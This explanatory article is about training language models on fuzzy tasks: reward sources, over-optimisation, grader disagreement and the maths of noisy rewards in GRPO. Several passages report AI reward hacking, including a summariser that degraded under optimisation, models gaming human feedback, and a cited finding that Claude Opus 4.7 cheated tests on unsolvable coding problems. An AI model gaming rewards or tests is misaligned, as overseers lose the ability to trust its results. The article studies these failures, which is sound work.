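# Training language models on fuzzy tasks that lack clear right or wrong feedback

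## What a fuzzy task is and how models are trained on feedback

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then train them further on feedback about how well they perform particular tasks. Some tasks suit this training much better than others. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can go through it line by line and accept it only if every step follows from what came before, so developers can reliably identify correct proofs to reward. But when a model is asked to work out what a research paper implies for its field, no software can determine whether the answer is good, and two specialists who have both read the paper carefully may grade it differently.

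Researchers call the proof a crisp task and the reading of the paper a fuzzy one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (the British government's research body for the risks of advanced AI), places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. It defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria for success: somebody can verify the result, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria for a good output, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

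The least fuzzy tasks are fairly easy to define. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems for AI systems, requires a program that is almost certain to reject wrong solutions and accept correct ones. It also includes a rough test of the problem's wording, in which two experts who read the description separately should write checkers that accept the same solutions. "Make this game more fun" clearly fails this test. A request to summarise a contract fails only in part, because two experts would probably both check the names and dates but disagree about what else matters.

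Most practical tasks fall somewhere between the two ends, and a single task can have both verifiable and fuzzy parts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides the assessment of an answer into weighted criteria and tags each one as verifiable or fuzzy. A criterion is verifiable if a program can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option or a time of day. It is fuzzy if assessing it still requires an understanding of language. Tasks that look clear-cut can also have fuzzy parts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. The system produces transcripts and counts, but somebody or something has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

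### Where the term comes from

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used "fuzzy tasks" for those where no simple algorithmic or hard-coded training signal is adequate. Her examples included giving health advice, summarising, answering questions and writing stories. Crisp tasks, which do have such a signal, can still be hard. Cotra's example was the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which makes moves that the best human players probably could not even recognise as good. Its training needed no human opinion about moves, because the result of each game supplied an exact signal. GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, seemed to have absorbed enough about symptoms and remedies to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would. But it tended to produce the sort of text a random internet user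 might write, and nobody had a formula for good health advice with which to train it to use that knowledge.

Her definition depends on what signals people have managed to construct, so people can disagree about particular cases. Cotra guessed that driving would mostly not qualify, because distance from other cars, position in the lane and smoothness of acceleration probably provide enough signal. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, defines fuzzy tasks in nearly the same way, as tasks whose training signals are hard to generate. But it lists driving through busy city streets among the difficult cases, because contexts vary and traffic laws sometimes conflict. A task could also stop being fuzzy in this sense if somebody invented an adequate check for it.

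Jan Leike, who worked on the supervision of AI systems at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, emphasized the answer rather than the feedback signal. In his July talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described yes-or-no questions for which nobody has the ground truth, meaning the true correctness or quality of an output whether or not anyone can observe it. His examples were which of two responses is better or less offensive, whether a statement is true, and whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. He thought that such tasks might not have one crisp, correct answer. These examples differ in kind, because whether someone came to harm is a fact that a grader may be unable to see, while which of two jokes is less offensive may depend on who hears them. That November, Leike published a post titled "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", and Bowkis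 and colleagues credit him with the idea of a spectrum.

The vocabulary has since spread to the measurement of AI systems. *benchmarking real work*, a post from May 2026, uses "fuzzy" to mean hard to evaluate. It warns that collections of test tasks such as HCAST contain too few fuzzy tasks, and so may overstate what AI systems can do in long pieces of real work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sorts fields of research along similar lines. He puts "number-go-up" work, where the main question is whether a clear quantitative metric improved, at one end and distinguishes it from normal science.

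### When people judge well and when they judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish tasks that are easy to supervise from those that are hard to supervise, and this matters at least as much for training as the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is a fuzzy task because it is very hard to write down a rule that separates pictures of buses from all other pictures. It is still easy to supervise, because people answer correctly almost without effort. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in the same category, and they attribute models' good performance at it to the reliable signal that people can give. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists widely accepted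 it without good evidence until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up.

A developer can reduce random grading errors by collecting more opinions, because the errors tend to cancel, but this doesn't work for systematic errors. Suppose nine graders vote on whether an answer is correct, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 73% of the time, and a larger panel would do better. If a shared misconception makes each grader right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse. Agreement among graders is therefore poor evidence that a task is easy to supervise, because they may agree on a wrong answer, as physicists once did about the aether.

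How hard a task is to supervise also depends on who is judging, since a specialist may see at once what a layperson would miss. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with cases where even specialists go wrong, because they expect AI systems to take over much of AI safety research and fear mistakes that no reviewer would catch. Their colleague Charlie Griffin suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that some tasks are fuzzy partly because directly testing an answer would be unsafe. In January 2026 Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had not made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", although its research on helping people supervise AI had concentrated on them for much of 2025.

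### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A language model takes in a prompt and produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt, and during training this distribution is called the policy. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, which shifts probability from some outputs to others.

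The simplest way to do this is imitation, called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the parameters to make the tokens of those answers more likely. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* shows how much difference further training can make. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only learned to continue text, was given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It completed the sentence with the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments of what looks like an online encyclopedia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained with imitation and the scoring methods described next, answered in two plain sentences.

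Imitation needs someone who can write a good answer, and it makes the model more likely to give that answer. It gives no direct information about other answers the model might have produced, including bad ones. This is a limitation for tasks like health advice, where the model may be able to do better than the people who write the examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The developer samples several outputs for a prompt from the policy, which is the model being trained. Each output receives a numerical reward. An update to the parameters then makes outputs with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely, and the cycle repeats with fresh samples from the updated policy. Whether a reward counts as high or low depends on what it is compared with. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) uses a common baseline, the average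 reward of the other outputs sampled for the same prompt. For example, if four answers to an arithmetic problem earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is 1/3 for each correct answer and 2/3 for each wrong one. Subtracting the baseline gives each correct answer a weight of +2/3 in the update and each wrong answer a weight of −2/3. This subtraction makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction.

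In many systems the policy also pays a penalty for moving away from the model with which training began. Write x for a prompt, y for an output, r(x, y) for its reward, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where E stands for the average over prompts and over outputs sampled from π. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy favours outputs that the starting model would rarely have produced. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty (Mittal and colleagues write β for it).

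This problem has an exact solution, and it is worth having because it shows what the reward does. For a given prompt, define

π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives τ · log Z(x) − τ · KL( π ‖ π′ ). The policy affects only the divergence, which cannot fall below zero and reaches zero only when π equals π′. So the ideal policy is the starting model with every output reweighted by the exponential of its reward over τ.

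The reweighting can be mild or drastic, depending on τ. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the starting model gives one output a probability of 1%, and that this output earns a reward of 1 while every alternative earns 0. The ideal policy gives that output a little under 3% when τ = 1 and more than 99% when τ = 0.1. Actual training only approximates this policy, because it takes a limited number of steps and can reward only the outputs it samples, but it shifts probability in the same direction.

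When τ is zero there is no penalty, and the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Mittal and colleagues note that a number of recent systems train this way and do well, commonly on tasks where a program can verify the answer. They associate the penalty mainly with tasks that have no such check, because there the policy may earn high reward in ways that defeat the purpose of the task (reward hacking). Cotra describes an early case from 2020, in which Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. When they optimised the reward too hard, the summaries became repetitive and sometimes offensive. The researchers dealt with this by penalising distance from the human examples.

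### Three sources of reward

This training method does not specify where r comes from, but in current practice it usually comes from one of three sources or a mixture of them.

- A fixed check is a program that compares the output with an answer key, runs it against a suite of tests or applies some similar rule, and the number it returns is called a verifiable reward.
- A reward model is a language model that developers have trained on pairs of outputs, with a human choice between the two in each pair, until it can give any new output a number that predicts how far people would prefer it.
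- A judge model is a language model that reads the prompt and the output, usually along with some instructions for grading, and returns a grade.

Fixed checks suit mathematics and programming. Lambert's *RLHF Book* dates the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to his team's work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024, and reports that the method has since taken up a fast-growing share of the computing used to develop new models. Reward models are older, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual recipe for them in 2022: imitation, then a reward model built from human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. The reward model replaces human graders in the last step because every new output needs a score, and people could not grade them quickly enough. Judge models remove even the need to collect comparisons, though developers who care about the result will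 want to compare the judge's grades with human ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* covers both verifiable and fuzzy criteria in one reward, and uses fixed checks for the verifiable ones.

A fixed check is possible only when someone can say in advance what a correct output looks like. Reward models and judge models don't need this, so they will score both a piece of arithmetic and an essay on the implications of a research paper, but the score doesn't show how well founded it is.

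### The reward as a proxy

On a fuzzy task, the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer cares about. If we split the reward into the output's true quality, q, and the grader's error, e, so that r = q + e, the weight on each output in the formula for the ideal policy becomes exp(q/τ) · exp(e/τ). An error in an output's favour therefore raises its probability exactly as much as an equal amount of true quality would. The output in the illustration above that rose from 1% to more than 99% might be a rare and excellent answer, or it might be confident nonsense that the grader mistook for one.

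This effect is visible on a crisp task, where the correct answers are known. Mittal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, using either a check of the final answer or the probability that the original model gave to the output as the reward. The probability is a crude but plausible proxy, because methods that favour a model's more probable answers had raised the scores of the small models they tested. With the answer check, the model finished training at 66.9% on a standard set of 500 problems. With the proxy, it scored 63.5% when they stopped training early and 19.6% when they let it run to the end. They attribute the collapse to length, because each extra token multiplies the output's probability by a number below one, so short outputs score well whether or not they contain a solution. When they held the length fixed, the final score was 60.0%.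 Researchers use the term over-optimisation for training past the point where raising the proxy still raises quality. The proxy here was deliberately simple and the model small, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about other systems.

Human approval is a far better proxy than that, but it is still a proxy. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the reward from human feedback as "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" and said that a model soon learns to game it (quoted in Willison, 2024). He asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Developers have since succeeded with large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. The *RLHF Book* still calls the signal from a reward model at best a proxy objective.

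Models can also cheat on fixed checks. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that on coding problems with no possible solution, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. But a programmer who suspects cheating can read the code or write a better test. Similarly, in the mathematics experiment, an answer key revealed the fall from 63.5% to 19.6%. A developer who trains a model to say what research papers imply has no answer key and would see only the reward going up.

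## Finding out why a task's feedback is unclear

When graders disagree, or a reward seems unrelated to quality, a developer should find out why before trying to fix the problem, because a fix for one cause may not work for another. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on data labelling and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on it. They describe managers of labelling projects who treated all low agreement as careless work, rejected the labels and declined to pay for them. Widespread disagreement is more likely to mean that the instructions are vague or that the material doesn't contain the answer, in which case new graders would disagree too.

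Harvey and colleagues trace bad labels to five sources: graders who ignore the instructions, ambiguous instructions, material that contains too little information, questions whose answers depend on personal values, and graders who are unsuited to the job, such as an AI system labelling what humans prefer. A developer training a language model also has to consider how much a check costs, how long it takes and whether it is safe.

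### Six causes of unclear feedback

Sometimes feedback is unclear because nobody has stated the goal. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request. The grading instructions can be just as vague. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one grader and emotionally supportive to another. These two graders could hold the same values and still give different grades, and a clearer instruction might get them to agree.

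In other cases the goal is clear and a check exists, but it takes a lot of work. The AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking every factual claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Spending more money improves the feedback in these cases. A developer can also do much of the work in advance by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests that makes each later check quick. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, suggests splitting a laborious check into narrower ones for language models to carry out, such as whether a legal memo's citations are accurate or whether a tax return satisfies each rule.

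Some outcomes arrive too late to be of much use in training. In Wei's example, anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits the general population. A strategy memo is easier to judge, because after six months some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Waiting helps only if the question will eventually be settled, and researchers may still disagree about the merits of a research agenda years after its publication.

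Competent judges may also disagree because they want different things. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared the same pairs of chatbot responses. Excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, people disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these disagreements that the researchers read, length played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. For example, one user had asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the graders had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. More votes on that pair would show how opinion is split, but wouldn't make either side wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that causes of disagreement can interact,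 since different groups of people may systematically read an ambiguous sentence differently.

Experts can agree and still be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. Scientists often correct such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this correction works well in physics, where researchers can readily test hypotheses, but less well in psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with much confidence.

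Finally, it may be unsafe to test the output. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but could kill some of them. An experiment in a petri dish is safe but may be a poor guide to how the drug affects patients.

For some goals, a developer can move along this trade-off gradually. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin gives the example of an AI system trained to make money, first with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and then by raising a company's valuation through any legal means. Each step brings more direct feedback and more financial and legal risk. He doubts that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has a comparable path. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence,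 observe the catastrophe and then correct the training. How much this matters depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to far more capable ones and whether capabilities grow smoothly or in jumps, and he leaves both questions open. If growth is smooth and the lessons carry over, safe tests on each generation would provide useful evidence about the next.

A task's feedback can be unclear for several of these reasons at once. A safety assessment of a new AI system may be expensive to check, rest on assumptions that all its reviewers share, and be dangerous to test by releasing the system. Paying for more reviewers would then address only part of the problem.

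### How far ease of checking governs learning

Wei claims that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he calls this the verifier's law. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes seconds.
3. Many checks can run at the same time.
4. The result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
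5. It is easy to rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

His explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The first property, which he labels "objective truth", requires only agreement, so the physicists who believed in the aether would have met it. A shared mistake like theirs violates the fourth property instead.

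Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that a model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward. Otherwise, he thinks, developers must rely on imitation or hope that skills learned on other tasks will generalise. He therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag behind mathematics and code.

There is little evidence for a strict law. Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. But he says a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that language models were better at checking solutions, relative to producing them, on mathematics problems, logic puzzles and Sudoku than on the other tasks in the study. On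 those other tasks, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it, which fits earlier work showing that models could improve themselves on Sudoku but not on factual recall. This supports the premise that some tasks are inherently easier to verify, but the study didn't measure how quickly models learn them in training, so it can't establish that learning speed is proportional to ease of verification.

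Everyday writing is a useful test of Wei's law, because models write competent emails and summaries although no program can determine whether an email is good. If the law covers only automatic checks, it would wrongly predict slow progress here. It fits better if a quick human judgement counts as verification. Cunningham classes whether a joke is funny as easy to verify, since human judgement is itself the ground truth, and a reward model can then extend people's judgements to many new outputs. Yet the graders in Zhang and colleagues' datasets often disagreed, so writing fits poorly with the law's condition that everyone agrees on what is good. Models also learn a great deal about ordinary prose by imitating it, as Karpathy's account allows. The most defensible version of the law is therefore the weaker claim that easy-to-get and reasonably accurate feedback speeds up learning, whether or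 not it comes from a program, and some fuzzy tasks have such feedback.

A task may also look impossible to check because the attempts are so poor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a trial in which 12 language models tried to reproduce one experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, and a judge that sees only six pixels picks the winner. Each model had three attempts, which were graded against 14 requirements for a correct reproduction. The number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onwards, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed as a whole, so grading each attempt only as a pass or fail would have suggested a sudden jump in ability.

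The earliest attempts were so far from correct that the 14 requirements could hardly have separated better ones from worse ones, so a developer in 2023 might have concluded that the task didn't suit a verifiable reward. This evidence comes from a single task that is largely code and has a published answer, and it may not apply to judging new research ideas. Still, it gives developers a reason to look for partial credit before deciding that a task has no usable check.

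### Measuring the problem

A developer can learn a good deal about the cause by grading a modest sample of outputs several times in different ways.

The simplest test is to have the same grader grade the same outputs again after some time. If graders often reverse their own decisions, much of the disagreement between them is probably noise. If each grader is consistent but they differ from one another, they probably have different tastes or read the instructions differently. Few researchers run this test. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported it, and they note that nobody has settled how long to wait between the two gradings.

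Repeated grading can also reveal that a grader had no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave when asked again later. They also recommend checking whether grades stay the same when the wording or order changes, because people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate". They analysed two datasets of human ratings of AI outputs, and when they removed the most inconsistent graders, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The verdict therefore depends on which graders are kept, but those who remain aren't necessarily right, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be consistent and may still be measuring the wrong thing.

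The next comparison is between graders, and raw agreement can be misleading here. Suppose, as an illustration, that two graders each pass 80 of 100 outputs and give the same verdict on 80 of them. This looks like strong agreement. But two people who passed 80% of outputs at random would both pass an output with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

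κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is low in this example because the graders often disagree about which outputs fail. Both pass 70 outputs, both fail 10, and each fails another 10 that the other passes, so when one grader fails an output, the other agrees only half the time. If each grader had passed 50 outputs instead of 80, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 80 matching verdicts would have given a kappa of 0.6.

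Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. No accepted threshold separates good kappas from bad ones, and Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent. A low kappa is best treated as a reason to read the disputed outputs. Harvey and colleagues recommend letting graders mark an output as impossible to judge, as a way to separate missing information from vague instructions.

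Comparing novices' grades with experts' shows whether the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge. If experts agree while novices disagree, the task probably needs better-qualified graders, and the problem is largely their cost. If experts disagree too, the developer should look at the goal and at differences in taste. Developers often treat expert grades on a small sample as the correct answers, known as gold labels, and test other graders against them. Two researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed warned that a sample that doesn't represent the real task will systematically miss problems. For instance, a developer who picks only clear cases for the experts will learn little about the difficult ones.

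None of these comparisons can reveal an error that all the graders share. In the illustration, suppose that 15 of the 70 outputs that both graders passed contain the same plausible mistake, and that neither grader knows enough to notice it. Kappa would be 0.375 with or without those mistakes, because the calculation uses only the graders' verdicts. Even a kappa of 1 would not rule out a shared error.

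The same limit applies when developers use human agreement as the standard for an automatic grader. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) presents a program that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, and reports that the program agrees with humans as often as humans agree with each other. This is good evidence that the program can replace the human graders, but it may also repeat any mistakes they share. To find those mistakes, a developer needs evidence other than the graders' judgments, such as an experiment, a later outcome or a set of outputs with known flaws.

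### Collecting tasks from finished work

All this measurement takes expert time, which can be prohibitive for long tasks. One proposal for software work is to collect tasks from engineers who have just finished them. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes a short note on what they intend to do. Afterwards they save the solution, and a language model turns the note into a full task description with grading criteria. The engineer checks the description and the criteria. An AI agent then attempts the task from the saved copy, and either a judge model or the engineer grades the result.

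The engineer already knows what the work involved, so they should be able to grade it much faster than a stranger could. Each grade should take about 5% of the effort of doing the task. For a task that took ten hours, that target would be half an hour per grade, and 20 grades would take as long as the original work. The engineer can judge whether the agent's work could have replaced their own, which is a fairly concrete question. Clear failures should take less effort to grade than borderline cases.

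This reduces the effort of checking and helps to state the goal. It does little to correct a misconception that the engineer and the agent share, and an engineer might also mark down a good solution because it differs from their own. Strategy documents and exploratory research would remain difficult, because even the person who did the work may not know whether it was good.

The table below matches each cause with a sign to look for and some remedies to consider.

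| Cause | Typical sign | Candidate remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is unstated | Grades converge once the instructions are clearer | Write a rubric; ask the user what they want |
| Checking is expensive | Experts agree when they have enough time | Split the check into parts; prepare tests or reference answers |
| The outcome arrives late | Opinions differ now, but events will settle the matter | Train on past cases with known outcomes |
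| Experts disagree | Each expert is consistent but they differ from one another | Keep the range of judgements; adapt to the user |
| Experts agree but are wrong | Agreement is high, but outside evidence contradicts it | Scalable oversight; train on easier tasks and test whether the skill generalises |
| Trying the output out is unsafe | The only direct test could cause serious harm | Use safer proxies and check how well they predict the real result |

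## What sparse and noisy rewards teach a model

A developer who can grade outputs may still run into two problems in training. The model may almost never produce an output that passes, so nearly every reward is zero, and the grader may sometimes pass a bad output or fail a good one. We can use basic probability to estimate roughly how much each problem harms training, at least when the grader's mistakes are random. Researchers have also corrupted graders on purpose to study the effects, mostly in mathematics and programming, where they know the right answers.

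### Training on a group of outputs

Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a version of the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating described earlier. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes how GRPO turns rewards into updates. The policy first generates a group of K outputs for one prompt. The training program then subtracts the whole group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. The result is the output's advantage, which determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that output's probability.

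In symbols, output i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where r̄ is the group's average reward and s its standard deviation. Suppose that one output in a group of eight passes and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the passing output has an advantage of +2.65 and each failing one −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1. A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one.

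Generating outputs is slow, so the program may update the policy several times on one batch before sampling again. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the full loop. GRPO usually limits these repeated updates with clipping. It compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy generated the output, and it stops pushing once the ratio has moved far enough in the intended direction, for example above 1.2 when raising the probability or below 0.8 when lowering it.

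### When every output gets the same reward

Suppose the grader only passes or fails outputs, and each output for a certain prompt passes with probability p. The K outputs all pass with probability p^K and all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In both cases every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. The chance of this is

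p^K + (1 − p)^K

If each output succeeds with probability p, the chance that all eight outputs in a group get the same reward is about 92% when p = 0.01, 43% when p = 0.1 and under 1% when p = 0.5. It rises again for easy prompts, reaching 43% when p = 0.9. At p = 0.01, the policy has to generate about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 outputs, to get one group with different rewards to learn from. Larger groups help, but even with 64 outputs, the chance of a complete tie at p = 0.01 is 53%.

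*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of imperfect graders, reports that ties are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. It describes DAPO, a version of GRPO that filters tied groups out of the updates, though generating those groups still takes compute.

Rad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simplified model of training with an error-free grader. In their model, the policy's success rate p on a prompt grows at a speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). Growth is fastest at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.01 it is less than a hundredth as fast. At p = 0 it stops, because training can only reinforce solutions that the policy sometimes produces. More computing power won't help with such a prompt unless something else first gives the policy a chance of success.

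### Which step earned the reward

A group with both passes and failures shows which outputs were better, but not why. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a 40-step research plan fails because step 31 confuses two variables, training makes the 30 sound steps before it less likely along with the mistake. If another plan succeeds despite a careless step, training reinforces that step too. Working out which part of an output deserves the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

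With enough data, some of this confusion averages out. When a harmless step appears equally often in good and bad outputs, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. But long outputs rarely share many steps, so the averaging takes many samples. Length also makes success rarer. A policy that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes 40 steps without a mistake about 13% of the time. At 90% per step, that drops to about 1.5%.

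On fuzzy tasks, developers often care about the steps a model takes to reach its answer. Someone who asks a model to judge an argument, for example, wants sound reasons as well as the right verdict. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the developer's goal is valid reasoning, crediting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a grading error.

### Errors that fall at random

Now suppose that the grader wrongly passes a bad output with probability a and wrongly fails a good one with probability b. If a share p of the outputs are good, the average reward is

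p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a grader passes bad outputs with probability a and fails good ones with probability b, a good output earns 1 − b on average and a bad one earns a. The gap between them is 1 − a − b (Youden's index, or J) instead of 1. The errors also add a constant a to every output's average reward, but this makes no difference because GRPO subtracts the group's average. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the gap is 0.7, and training should still move in the right direction but more slowly. When a + b = 1, the grades contain no information about quality. When a + b exceeds 1, bad outputs earn more than good ones on average, and training makes the policy worse.

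Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect but not its direction. For large groups, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs becomes

J / √( q(1 − q) )

where q = a + Jp is the share of outputs that pass. This makes the type of error matter. Take a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and a grader with J = 0.7. If all its errors are false fails, the gap is 82% of what an error-free grader would give. If they are all false passes, it is only 43%, because most outputs are bad and many of them now pass. On an easy prompt with p = 0.9, the two percentages swap.

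False passes are especially troublesome when good outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are good and the grader passes all of them along with 5% of the bad ones, only about one in six passing outputs is good. The average update still favours good outputs, but most rewards go to bad ones.

All this assumes that the grader's chance of error depends only on whether the output is good. If the grader is more likely to pass wrong answers that sound confident, for example, the policy can earn more reward by sounding confident, and J no longer predicts what the policy will learn.

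Rad and colleagues tested the random case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against a set of tests and then flipped the result with fixed probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

| False passes (a) | False fails (b) | J | Problems solved after training |
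|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction where the formula predicts, and false passes do more harm than false fails at the same J, as expected on problems the model usually gets wrong. Rad and colleagues predict that with enough training, every grader with a positive J would lead to the same final accuracy. They stopped after 1,410 updates, when the scores were still far apart, so their experiment doesn't show whether that prediction is right.

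### Why random rewards sometimes raise scores

Random rewards improved one maths model's score, although by the same reasoning they should have taught it nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Its score started at 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding outputs at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a supposedly wrong key raised it by 24.1.

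Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. Qwen's gains also shrank on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose questions are newer than the models' training data. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and training on correct answers clearly worked better.

Shao and colleagues found that 65% of the Qwen model's answers contained Python code before training. The model couldn't run the code, but these answers were right much more often than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share above 90%. Making the model start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The model already had a good method, and using it more often was enough to improve its accuracy.

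A random reward can't favour code by itself, so another part of the training must do so. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Suppose clipping stops an upward push once a token's probability has grown by 20%. A token at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%, but a token at 90% never reaches it, because no probability can be 108%. Clipping limits downward pushes on both tokens. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens likelier. When the researchers turned clipping off, the models no longer improved reliably, although individual runs still got better or worse by chance.

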